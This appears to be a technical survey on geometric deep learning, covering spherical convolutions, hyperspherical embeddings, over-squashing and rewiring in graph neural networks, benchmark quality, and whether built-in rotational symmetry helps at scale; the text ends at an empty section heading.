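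Even a small region of a sphere is curved, and no flat map of it can keep all distances, because a circle on a sphere has a shorter circumference than a flat circle of the same radius. On Earth, the circumference is 0.4% shorter for a radius of 1,000 km and 10% shorter for a radius of 5,000 km. Distortion therefore grows with the size of the region, from almost none on a map of a city to a great deal on a map of the world.

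Putting data from a sphere on a flat grid distorts them, which causes problems for convolutional networks because they slide one small filter over an image and so treat every part of it alike. Global weather data usually come on a grid of latitude and longitude. With a spacing of 0.25 degrees, every cell measures 27.8 km from north to south, but its width shrinks from 27.8 km at the equator to 13.9 km at latitude 60 and 0.5 km at latitude 89. A filter three cells wide therefore covers 83 km at the equator and 1.5 km at latitude 89. On this grid, a round storm at latitude 60 looks twice as wide as it is tall, so the network has to learn its shape again for each latitude. The grid also gives high latitudes too much weight, since half of its rows lie beyond latitude 45 but cover only 29% of the Earth's surface. Joining the left and right edges of the grid makes longitude continuous, but the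 cells are still stretched.

A spherical convolution rotates the filter over the globe instead of sliding it across a map, so its output rotates with its input. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) explains this property, called equivariance, in detail. Cohen, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *Spherical CNNs*, compute the match between filter and data for every rotation using spherical harmonics, wave patterns on a sphere that correspond to sines and cosines on a line. They tested the method on handwritten digits projected onto a sphere. When all digits had the same orientation, a flat network classified 98% correctly and the spherical one 96%. After training on upright digits, the flat network classified 11% of randomly rotated digits correctly and the spherical one 94%.

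The Earth is a less clear case than the digits, because its rotation makes weather at the poles different from weather at the equator. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, started from a weather network that breaks the data into flat waves, as if the map were a rectangle that repeats in both directions. They traced visual artefacts and an artificial loss of energy in its forecasts to this assumption. Their version with spherical harmonics stayed stable for a simulated year, or 1,460 six-hour forecasts, each starting from the one before.

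Comparisons of forecast accuracy are weaker evidence about the effect of geometry. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), which computes on a mesh of nearly evenly spaced points around the globe, was more accurate than Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of 252 measures. Pangu-Weather works on the latitude-longitude grid and learns corrections for position. The two models also differ in architecture and training, so the mesh may account for only part of the lead. Pangu-Weather had itself beaten a leading physics-based forecast, so a model using a flat grid with learned corrections can still forecast accurately.

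### Embeddings of fixed length

Designers also place data on a sphere when the data have no spherical structure. They divide each embedding by its length, so that every point lies on a sphere of radius 1, usually in hundreds of dimensions. The inner product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP normalizes its embeddings this way, and so did the flat few-shot classifier that matched the hyperbolic ones.

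Fixing the length of all vectors, which places them on a sphere, is useful in contrastive learning. This method trains a model to place two versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, close together and different items far apart. Without a fixed length, the model can lower its loss by making all vectors longer, which increases the differences between them without improving their directions. The sphere's surface is also finite, so the model can't push all items apart indefinitely, and the best it can do is spread them evenly.

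Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, made this precise with two measures. Alignment is the average squared distance between two versions of the same item. Uniformity is

log( average of e^(−2‖u − v‖²) ),

where u and v are the embeddings of two random items, and lower values are better. If a model maps everything to one point, alignment is a perfect 0, but uniformity is also 0, its worst value. If the points are spread evenly in many dimensions, most pairs are nearly perpendicular, with a squared distance of about 2, so uniformity is close to −4. Wang and Isola proved that the usual contrastive loss comes to optimise both measures as the number of contrasting items grows. Training on the two measures directly gave similar or better results.

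### Spherical codes in generative autoencoders

A variational autoencoder compresses each item to a short code and learns to rebuild the item from it. A penalty also pulls the codes towards a fixed distribution, normally a bell curve centred on the origin, so that the model can generate new items from random codes. In few dimensions, this crowds the codes together near the origin and may tear a pattern that forms a loop. *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* (Davidson, Falorsi and colleagues, 2018) instead pulls the codes towards an even spread over the surface of a sphere, which has no middle. On handwritten digits, the spherical version modelled unseen images better with up to ten dimensions, the two were about level at 20, and the ordinary version was better at 40.

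The dimension determines where points drawn from a bell curve lie. In two dimensions, their average distance from the origin is 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.66, so they fill the middle. In 40 dimensions, the average is 6.3 and the standard deviation 0.7, so nearly all of them lie in a thin shell. The ordinary autoencoder's bell curve is then already close to a sphere, and the crowding disappears. The spherical version also has a disadvantage that grows with dimension, because it describes its uncertainty about a code with one number for all directions, while the ordinary version has one for each.

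### Fixed length in language models

The same reasoning suggests that fixing the length of vectors should hardly restrict a large model, since it removes only one of perhaps a thousand degrees of freedom from each vector, so any benefit would have to come from easier training. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *nGPT* with a transformer, the standard design for language models. They kept the embeddings, the internal states and the vectors that make up the weight matrices at length 1. Each layer computes a new point on the sphere, and the model moves its current state part of the way towards it, with a learned step size for each coordinate.

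The model needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard transformer to reach the same accuracy, with larger gains on longer texts. Fixing vector lengths also stops the weights from growing during training and makes weight decay unnecessary, so better-behaved optimisation could explain much of the gain. Standard transformers also already rescale their states before each layer. The comparison therefore supports controlling vector lengths, but it doesn't show that language has a spherical structure.

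## When does it help to compute along a graph?

In flat, spherical and hyperbolic space alike, a model can compare any two items directly, because every pair of points has a distance. A graph neural network is more restricted, because in each layer a node receives information only from its neighbours. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, study a common version, in which the vector h_v of node v becomes

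σ( W₁h_v + W₂ Σ h_u + b ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Researchers call this procedure message passing. All nodes share the same matrices, so a trained network also works on new nodes and new graphs, whereas a table of learned positions has no entry for a node that joins later.

In the small taxonomy, *poodle* receives information about *dog* after one layer, about *mammal* after two, and about *cat* and *horse* after three. The number of layers therefore limits how many links information can travel. Message passing works well if linked nodes are informative about each other and if information from distant nodes is not lost as it passes through the nodes in between.

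### What neighbours are worth

Suppose nodes belong to two classes, and each node's only feature is +1 or −1, depending on its class, plus independent random noise. A layer averages the features of a node and its ten neighbours, which divides the noise by √11, or about 3.3. If all ten neighbours share the node's class, the signal is unchanged and the classes become 3.3 times as easy to tell apart. If only five do, the signal shrinks to 1/11 of its strength, and the average separates the classes less well than the node's own feature. Averaging helps if at least seven share its class. It also helps if none do, because the signal changes sign but the classes are still 2.7 times as easy to tell apart, so neighbours can be informative even when they belong to the other class.

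Real datasets vary just as much. *Neural Message Passing on Structural Interaction Graphs for Fully-Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists the accuracy of a graph-free MLP and of GCN, which averages in this way. On a network of computer products sold by Amazon, the MLP scored 58.3% and GCN 84.7%. On a network of US airports, the scores were 22.9% and 53.3%. On Actor, a network of film actors, GCN scored 30.4%, below the MLP's 34.0%.

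Using separate matrices for a node and its neighbours helps preserve the node's own information. In the Roman-Empire dataset, the nodes are words of a Wikipedia article, and the task is to predict each word's grammatical role, which linked words rarely share. *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) reports that a plain GCN, which uses the same matrix for a node and its neighbours, scored 44.4% on this task, while a plain GraphSAGE, which uses separate matrices, scored 80.8%.

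### Too many nodes for one vector

After d layers, the root of a binary tree has received information from 2^d nodes at distance d, and it must store all of it in a vector of fixed length. At distance 20, that is more than a million nodes. Alon and Yahav (2020) named this problem over-squashing in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* and built a task to isolate it.

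In Alon and Yahav's task, all links in a binary tree point towards the root. Each leaf has a letter and a different number of blue nodes attached. The root also has blue nodes, and the network must output the letter of the leaf with the same number. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from graph to graph, so the network can't memorise it. Alon and Yahav measured accuracy on the training data, so a low score means that the network could not fit even the examples it had seen.

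With vectors of 32 numbers, GCN fitted trees of depth 3 perfectly but reached only 70% accuracy at depth 4, where GAT reached 100%. None of the networks fitted depth 5. Alon and Yahav attribute GAT's extra level to its learned weights, which let it ignore the branch that doesn't contain the answer, so one vector has to hold information from only half of the leaves.

The vectors were far from full when training failed. Ignoring the order of siblings, the letters can be arranged on a tree of depth r in (2^r)!/2^(2^r − 1) ways. Recording one arrangement takes 87 bits at depth 5, while a vector of 32 numbers at 32 bits each holds 1,024 bits. By this count, 32 numbers are enough up to depth 7, and depth 7 itself needs only 19. In practice, even vectors of 512 numbers got no further than depth 7, so gradient descent evidently fails to find the compact code.

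Alon and Yahav then looked for over-squashing in QM9, a set of about 130,000 small molecules whose quantum-chemical properties a network must predict. In networks that others had already tuned, they let every atom exchange messages with every other atom in the last layer only. The average error fell by 42%, while doubling the length of the vectors reduced it by only 5.5%. Most of the networks already had enough layers for information to cross the whole molecule, so the gain did not come from longer reach. When every layer connected all atoms, the error was 16 times as high as with the real bonds, so the network did need the graph. The molecules are weaker evidence of over-squashing than the trees, though, because connecting all atoms in the last layer also gives each atom a summary of the whole molecule, which might reduce the error even without a bottleneck.

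### Bottlenecks and negative curvature

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, measure over-squashing by how much a node's final vector changes when the input of a distant node changes. For nodes i and s that are d links apart, the change after d layers is at most

(αβ)^d · (Â^d)_is.

Here α and β limit how steep the network's learned functions can be. Â is a table with an entry for every link, including a link from each node to itself, and each entry is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' numbers of links. In a binary tree, each node between a leaf and the root divides the influence by four, so the second factor at distance d is 4^(−(d − 1))/√6, which is 0.0016 at distance 5 and 0.0000016 at distance 10. The paper gives 1/(2 · 3^(d − 1)), but an inner node has four links when its link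 to itself is counted. Steeper functions can offset the decay, but the network has to learn them.

Topping and colleagues locate the bottlenecks by extending curvature to graphs. Two paths that start out parallel come together on a sphere, stay parallel in flat space and spread apart in hyperbolic space. The corresponding patterns in a graph are triangles, squares and trees. Topping and colleagues use these patterns to give every link a curvature, which is always above −2. The curvature is closest to −2 when the link is a bridge between two well-connected nodes whose neighbourhoods have no other short connection.

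Their theorem concerns a link from i to j with curvature at most −2 + δ, where δ must be small compared with the numbers of links at i and j. After two layers, the input of i then has an average influence below (αβ)²δ^(1/4) on a set of more than 1/δ nodes beyond j. This is a weak guarantee. If every inner node of a tree has D links, the curvature of an inner link is 4/D − 2, and the condition on δ holds only when D is above 16, so the theorem does not apply to a binary tree, the standard example of over-squashing. For δ^(1/4) to fall to a tenth, each inner node would need 40,000 links.

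As a remedy, Topping and colleagues propose rewiring the graph before training. Their algorithm picks the link with the most negative curvature, adds a new link nearby that creates a triangle or square around it, and repeats. It can also remove links with very positive curvature. Other methods use a different measure of curvature or insert an expander, which spreads messages well because its nodes are so well connected. This connectivity is also why expanders are hard to fit into flat space.

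### Does rewiring help?

Tori, Holst and Ginis (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Curvature-Based Rewiring and the Role of Hyperparameters in GNNs*, checked which links the algorithm picks in 11 standard datasets. In eight of them, none of the chosen links met the theorem's condition for identifying a bottleneck, and the highest share in any dataset was 15%. They also showed that the proof needs only a weaker condition, which 4% to 70% of the chosen links met, depending on the dataset.

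They then trained networks with 800 random combinations of settings per dataset. Rewiring the graph did not consistently improve accuracy over leaving it unchanged, whichever version of curvature they used, and they attribute the published gains to lucky settings. But their search included extreme settings, and many of the networks trained badly. On Cora, a citation network, the best tenth of the unrewired runs averaged only 59% accuracy.

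Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) found a similar result with tuned networks in *Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing*, which tested three rewiring methods at depths from 2 to 64 layers. On Cora, the plain GCN scored 77.1% and the rewired ones between 75.4% and 77.7%. The expander method raised accuracy by 3.6 points on Amazon's computer products and lowered it by 8.1 on its photo products. Topping and colleagues' algorithm raised accuracy by 6.4 points on Proteins, where the network classifies whole molecules, and lowered it by 10.3 on a similar dataset, Enzymes. The paper used two measures of curvature, and in none of the ten datasets was less negative curvature associated with higher accuracy on both.

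Kormann and colleagues conclude that most of these tasks don't need distant information. The plain GCN did best with two layers on all seven node-classification datasets. GCNII, a design that stays accurate with many layers, scored 76.3% on Cora with both 2 and 64 layers. On Roman-Empire, however, GCNII's score rose from 56.9% with two layers to 65.1% with four. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that bottlenecks tend to separate groups with different labels, so the blocked messages would have been of little use. Their results provide little evidence about tasks that do depend on distant nodes.

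Part of the disagreement is about what over-squashing means. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, separate bottlenecks in the graph, such as a bridge, from bottlenecks in the computation, where too many messages reach one node. A hub with thousands of neighbours can overload its vector in a single layer. Mishayev et al. (2025), in *Short-Range Oversquashing*, also found the computational bottleneck in short-range tasks. In popular artificial long-range tasks, they found that the problem was instead a training signal that fades over many layers. *gLSTM* (2025) keeps over-squashing as an umbrella term but accepts that remedies for one kind of bottleneck may not fix the other. Rewiring, for example, can shorten a path but doesn't reduce the load on a hub.

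### Networks that use a graph they should ignore

A network can ignore its graph by setting W₂ to zero. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution. They generated graphs with random links, and each graph's label depended only on the sum of its node features. A network that received the links scored 94.5%, and the same network without them scored 97.5%.

This happens because gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes. If every node has r neighbours, the sum over neighbours counts each feature r times, so a weight in W₂ has r times the effect of the same weight in W₁. For a simple one-layer network, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that training ends with W₂ = rW₁. With ten neighbours per node, messages then contribute 100 times as much to the output as the nodes' own features do, even though the labels don't depend on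 the links.

This does no harm when all nodes have the same number of neighbours, because the output is still proportional to the plain sum of the features. When the numbers vary, the network gives too much weight to well-connected nodes. A network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node scored 100% on other such regular graphs but 75.9% on star graphs. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also prove that the error can be 25% or more on graphs unlike those in training, even with unlimited training data, because nothing in the training graphs corrects the network.

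They then compared networks on real data. The table gives the score without the graph, the best score of four graph networks on the original graph, and the best score after adding links between poorly connected nodes to make the graph more regular. The scores are percent accuracies, except in the last two rows, which use other measures on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | No graph | Original graph | More regular graph |
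|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 64.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| D&D (proteins) | 77.5 | 74.5 | 77.1 |
| Proteins | 74.1 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| IMDB-B (film actors) | 70.0 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Reddit-B (discussions) | 80.9 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| NCI1 (chemical compounds) | 72.8 | 80.5 | 83.1 |
| mol-hiv (molecules) | 69.5 | 80.5 | 82.4 |
| mol-pcba (molecules) | 15.0 | 29.1 | 30.5 |

The graph clearly helps in the last four rows, with a near doubling on mol-pcba, the largest dataset. Making the graph more regular helped every network on every dataset, though some of that gain may come from having an extra setting to tune. Choosing the best of four networks also slightly favours the graph columns.

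### Do the benchmarks need their graphs?

Graph-free networks had already matched graph networks on Disease and Airport, and since 2025 researchers have questioned whether the graphs in benchmarks generally help. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues replaced the bonds of molecules with a fixed expander graph unrelated to chemistry. In five of nine comparisons, networks did at least as well with the expander as with the real bonds.

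That result is weaker evidence against using the real graph than it seems. On mol-hiv, the study's networks scored between 67 and 70 with either graph, while the 2023 networks in the table reached 80.5 with the real one, so the study's networks may have been too weak to use the bonds. On another of the three datasets, scores varied by up to 12 points between runs. The networks using the expander beat the graph-free network on mol-hiv by about 4 to 5 points, so some of the gain that papers credit to a graph may come from letting nodes exchange information, whichever nodes are connected.

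Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in a paper that was already available. On Cornell, a small network of university web pages, the best published MLP score beat every other method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. This comparison favours the MLP, because the best of many published scores on a small dataset is partly luck. Old datasets of this kind are nevertheless becoming more popular, and 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that Ritzert compared used at least one of them.

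How much a graph helps also depends on the node features, so a dataset that needs its graph with one set of features may need it much less with another. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) replaced the word features in the Roman-Empire dataset with features from RoBERTa, a language model, and the accuracy of an MLP that doesn't use the graph rose from 44.3% to 76.4%.

*No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes checking a dataset before training by measuring how much variety its links and its features each contain. The Reddit datasets did well on both measures, and the IMDB datasets did poorly. This agrees with the table above, where the graph adds 9.7 points on Reddit-B and 3.1 on IMDB-B.

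### Attention over all nodes

In a graph transformer, every node can attend to every other node, and the graph is usually only extra information, such as the distance between two nodes. Messages do not have to pass through intermediate nodes, which should help when distant nodes matter or when the links are arbitrary. One such case is COCO-SP, which turns photographs into graphs by linking adjacent image regions. In a single run by Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, a graph transformer scored 0.29 on COCO-SP and a message-passing network scored 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1.

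Elsewhere, better tuning has closed much of the gap between message passing and graph transformers. On PCQM4Mv2, a set of several million molecules, papers usually report an error of about 0.12 for message passing and 0.083 to 0.091 for graph transformers. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues got 0.0898 with a larger, retuned message-passing network. This cut the best transformer's lead from 30% to 7%, although further tuning might have improved the transformers too.

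Neither design dominates overall. In Ritzert's collection, message-passing networks have the best result on 47.2% of datasets and graph transformers on 39.1%, and these shares have barely changed in two years. Message passing leads on tasks that label single nodes, and transformers are slightly ahead on tasks that label whole graphs. One reason may be the amount of computation that attention requires. Attention over all nodes takes 324 comparisons for a molecule of 18 atoms, but about 29 billion for a citation network of 169,343 papers, which has only 1.2 million links.

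With enough data and computing power, a model may not need a graph, even for molecules. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on atom positions. The transformer's errors were comparable to those of a leading graph network with 6 million parameters, given the same amount of training computation. It learned to give nearby atoms more weight, a preference that is built into graph networks.

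For data in tables, a graph can provide useful features even when computing along it doesn't help. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) found that boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no rules, beat all three graph neural networks even though the trees used no links. Adding the features of neighbouring companies and administrators raised the trees' score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) reports larger, stable gains on transaction data when such tree models receive quantities computed from the graph as extra columns.

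## Does building in a symmetry still help when data are plentiful?

The energy of a molecule does not depend on which way the molecule faces. A network that takes raw atom positions as input has to learn this from examples, unless its designers build the rule into it. Building in a symmetry is like choosing hyperbolic space to embed a tree, because both restrict the model to solutions that fit a known structure. The restriction should help when examples are few, but researchers disagree about whether it still helps when there are tens of millions.

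### Invariance and equivariance

Put one atom at (0, 0, 0) and another at (1, 0, 0), and suppose they attract each other, so that the force on the second atom is (−2, 0, 0). A quarter turn about the vertical axis moves the second atom to (0, 1, 0). The force on it becomes (0, −2, 0), so it has turned with the molecule, while the energy is the same as before. A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, and equivariant if the output transforms in the corresponding way. For any rotation R of the atom positions X, the energy E and the forces F satisfy

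E(RX) = E(X) and F(RX) = R F(X).

Ordinary network layers break the rule for forces. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged. Rotating that vector by half a turn gives (−1, −1), which an equivariant function would also have to leave unchanged, but ReLU maps it to (0, 0).

A network can handle rotations by taking in only distances and angles, which no rotation changes. It can also carry vectors through its layers and combine them only in ways that make the results rotate with the input. A third method, canonicalisation, computes a coordinate frame from the atoms and runs an ordinary network on positions measured in that frame. Data augmentation is a simpler alternative. It trains an ordinary network on examples that are randomly rotated each time they come up, so the network learns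 the symmetry approximately.

### What a symmetry should be worth

Suppose a finite group G of transformations leaves the right answer unchanged. For a task on a cubic grid, G might be the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself. One labelled example then fixes the answer for up to 24 inputs. A model can use this symmetry by averaging its output over all |G| transformed copies of the input, which makes the result invariant under G whatever the weights are.

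*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves that invariance reduces the data needed by kernel methods, which predict from similarities to the training examples. With n examples, an invariant method does about as well as an ordinary one with up to n·|G|, where |G| is the number of transformations in the symmetry group. The gain reaches the full factor of |G| only in the limit of many examples, and no method can exceed that factor under the paper's assumptions. The correct answer must also be invariant under the whole group. A digit classifier that ignores half turns can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, however much data it is trained on.

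Rotations in space form an infinite group, so the factor |G| doesn't apply to them directly. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) shows that a continuous symmetry lowers the number of dimensions the model has to learn in. In the standard bound for a function of smoothness s in d dimensions, the squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s + d)), and the symmetry reduces d. The three atoms of a water molecule have nine coordinates. Ignoring the molecule's location leaves six, and also ignoring its orientation leaves three, the distances between the atoms. For a molecule of 20 atoms, d is 57 after ignoring location and 54 after also ignoring orientation. With s = 57, ignoring orientation raises the exponent from 0.667 to 0.679, so the gain from reducing d is small for large molecules.

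### Measuring the exchange rate

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the factor |G| on an artificial task. The inputs are points in a ring around the origin, and the labels alternate around the ring in a pattern that repeats n times. Rotating the ring by 360/n degrees leaves the labels unchanged, so the rotation group has n members (|G| = n). Adly varied n from 1 to 12. All the models used the same small network of 1,185 parameters. One averaged its output over the n correct rotations, another averaged over n rotations by 0.7 times the correct angles, and a third did no averaging. Adly recorded how many training points each model needed to reach 80% accuracy in at least three of five runs.

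More petals make the task harder for every model, so Adly divided the number of points the plain network needed by the number the symmetric one needed. If symmetry reduces the number of points needed by a factor of n, this ratio doubles whenever n doubles, which Adly counts as an exchange rate of 1. The measured rate was 1.28. At n = 12, the plain network needed 6,400 points and the symmetric one 400, a ratio of 16, while the theory predicts at most 12.

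The experiment supports the claim that building in the symmetry saves training data, but it does not reliably measure how much. The training sizes doubled at each step, so every ratio is a power of two. The interval for the estimate is 0.92 to 2.05 when variation between runs is ignored, but −0.63 to 1.72 when it is included. A rerun with finer steps gave −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. In another rerun with fresh random starts, the symmetric model needed 1,600 points at n = 12.

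The misaligned rotations gave a clearer result, with an exchange rate of −0.77. The difference from the correct rotations was well outside the noise (interval 0.79 to 3.26), so averaging helps only over the right transformations. Adly also writes in the abstract that a wrong symmetry is worse than none, but the interval for that comparison (−1.93 to 1.48) includes zero.

Adly's augmented model never reached 80% accuracy with three or more petals. It was trained on the average of its outputs over the n rotated copies but tested on a single copy of each point, so its training did not require any single output to be right. When Adly also averaged the outputs at test time, the results matched the symmetric model's bit for bit. Ordinary augmentation penalises the error on each rotated copy separately. Adly did not test that method, so the low accuracy is not evidence against it.

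### General networks catch up

The best-known example of dropping built-in symmetry is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure. AlphaFold 2 placed atoms with a transformer equivariant to rotations and translations (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced this transformer with a module that works on raw coordinates and trains on randomly rotated and shifted copies. They found that the architecture didn't need equivariance and left it out for simplicity. The new system beat strong specialised methods in all but one category.

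AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can work without exact built-in symmetry, but Abramson and colleagues changed much else at the same time, so symmetry might still have helped. Also, only the module that places the atoms has a rotation symmetry to learn, because the 48 main blocks work on features of pairs of molecular units, which have no orientation.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) made a controlled comparison between a standard transformer and one with equivariance to rotations, shifts and reflections built in. Both were trained to predict how rigid objects move and collide, using 400,000 simulated scenes. After thousands of passes over a small dataset, the equivariant model was much more accurate than the standard one, but data augmentation closed the gap. When each example was used only once, augmentation made no difference, and the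 equivariant model's error was about half the standard model's at every compute budget.

The fitted error is 1.03/C^0.268 for the plain transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. To halve its error, the plain model needs 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as many operations. The two exponents agree within their uncertainty, so the equivariant model's advantage stayed roughly constant over the tested range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. That range is much too far from 10²⁷ operations, where the fitted curves would meet, to show whether the advantage would disappear there.

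Augmentation thus reduces the number of examples needed but requires more training. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) reports the same pattern. When one run continued well past the usual stopping point, the augmented model's error kept approaching the equivariant model's, but closing the gap completely would take an extremely large number of passes through the data. Networks can learn a good deal of symmetry this way. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does.

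The largest experiments use molecules. In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained transformer-like networks to predict energies and forces without building in rotational symmetry, leaving the networks to learn it. They then tested whether special encodings of angles and distances help. The table gives the errors with and without both encodings, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for energy and per ångström for forces.

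| Parameters | Training molecules | Energy error, with / without | Force error, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 1.46 / 1.75 | 9.35 / 10.21 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 1.16 / 1.25 | 6.88 / 7.55 |
| 35 million | 102 million | 0.85 / 0.98 | 6.61 / 7.22 |
| 85 million | 102 million | 0.67 / 0.64 | 5.10 / 5.23 |

The encodings clearly help in the first three rows. With the larger network and the larger dataset, they slightly increase the energy error and lower the force error by only 2.5%. The 85-million-parameter network also simulates molecules about 3.6 times as fast without the encodings. These results show that a large network can learn geometric features on its own. They are weaker evidence about exact symmetry, because none of the networks in the table had it.

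Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, went further and gave a transformer only atom types, coordinates, and overall charge and spin. This is the billion-parameter transformer described earlier, which matched a graph network with built-in rotational symmetry at equal training compute. They also fitted power laws to models of up to 90 million parameters, and these correctly predicted the error of a model with 306 million. Accuracy was still improving at a billion parameters.

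### Scaling exponents that depend on the architecture

If symmetry only reduces the error by a constant factor, a plain network can match it with a fixed multiple of the compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect. They trained four families of message-passing networks on up to 34 million molecules, showing each molecule once, and fitted the error to A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of atoms seen in training. Under this fit, the error falls as 1/C^γ when a compute budget C is split optimally between parameters and data. The last column gives the factor by which compute must grow to halve the error, calculated from γ.

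| Network | Geometric information in its messages | β (data) | α (parameters) | γ (compute) | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | ×130 |
| EGNN | Distances and vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | ×55 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | ×15 |
| eSEN | Vectors and higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | ×5.6 |

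Because the exponents differ this much, the gap between the networks widens as the budget grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that the slopes improved from the unconstrained to the higher-order networks when they measured compute in hours on identical graphics processors instead of in operations.

Augmentation did not raise the unconstrained network's exponent above its usual 0.14. On 1% of the data, the network overfitted after many passes. Random rotations stopped the overfitting and restored the usual exponent, but eSEN's lead kept growing with compute. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry, computed on five rotated copies of each molecule, made training take six times as much compute and left the exponent γ unchanged.

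Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should build in symmetry, especially at scale, but their table suggests that most of the improvement comes with richer geometric information. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations exactly, yet their compute exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, while the step from no symmetry to EGNN adds only 0.03. Within eSEN, raising the highest order of its tensors from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that removing the three dimensions of rotation is too small a change to explain the results.

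The study covers one domain, and its largest models had to fit on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. It excludes plain transformers because they trained unstably, although Kreiman and colleagues got one to work. It also leaves out denoising pretraining, in which a network first learns to restore disturbed atom positions. This pretraining has helped some unconstrained models.

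Comparing the same design with and without symmetry isolates its effect better. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) does this with a transformer that is equivariant to the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron. In predicting forces in simulated proteins, the symmetric version had a squared error 15% lower than the version without symmetry when the input was only the protein's backbone, and 9% lower when it included all atoms. These gains are far smaller than the gaps between the model families that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared.

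### Scarce data, narrow data and wider views

In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025) compared built-in symmetry with data augmentation, using the same network for both and changing only the coordinate frames. In the equivariant version, each atom gets a frame computed from its surroundings, and in the augmented version all atoms share one random frame. On QM9, the set of small molecules from the over-squashing experiments, the equivariant network's error fell faster as data grew, but the augmented network was sometimes more accurate with little data. This is nearly the opposite of the usual account, in which built-in symmetry does better when data are scarce and augmentation catches up later.

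Gerhartz and colleagues offer no explanation. One possible cause is that frames computed from the atoms can change abruptly. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe a nearly round shape with a tiny dent that fixes its frame. Moving the dent changes the shape only slightly but can rotate the frame by a large angle. Discontinuous codes for rotations have the same kind of fault, which might do the most harm when a network has few training examples.

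The benefit also depends on how much of the surrounding region a model takes as input. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, trained models to predict the effect of eddies too small for a simulation of turbulent flow to resolve. Among models given a neighbourhood of points, the equivariant one was the most accurate on every test of generalisation, with about half the parameters of the model trained with data augmentation. Models given only one point did no better than a formula from 1979, with or without the symmetry built in.

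Plentiful data may also cover only a few orientations. *Certified World Models* (2026) trained networks to predict a physical system from examples within a 50-degree wedge and tested them around the full circle. Inside the wedge, a plain network with 337,000 parameters beat an equivariant one 56 times smaller. The equivariant network's error hardly changed with direction, but outside the wedge the plain network's error was 10 to 155 times as large. Increasing the plain network's size 88-fold did not remove the gap, but augmenting the data with rotations through the full circle did. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) also found that augmentation over the whole group closed the gap in task performance, though the network never became exactly equivariant. A developer who knows the symmetry can therefore build it into the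 network or augment over the whole group, but adding examples from the same few directions does not replace either method.

### Different accounting or different facts?

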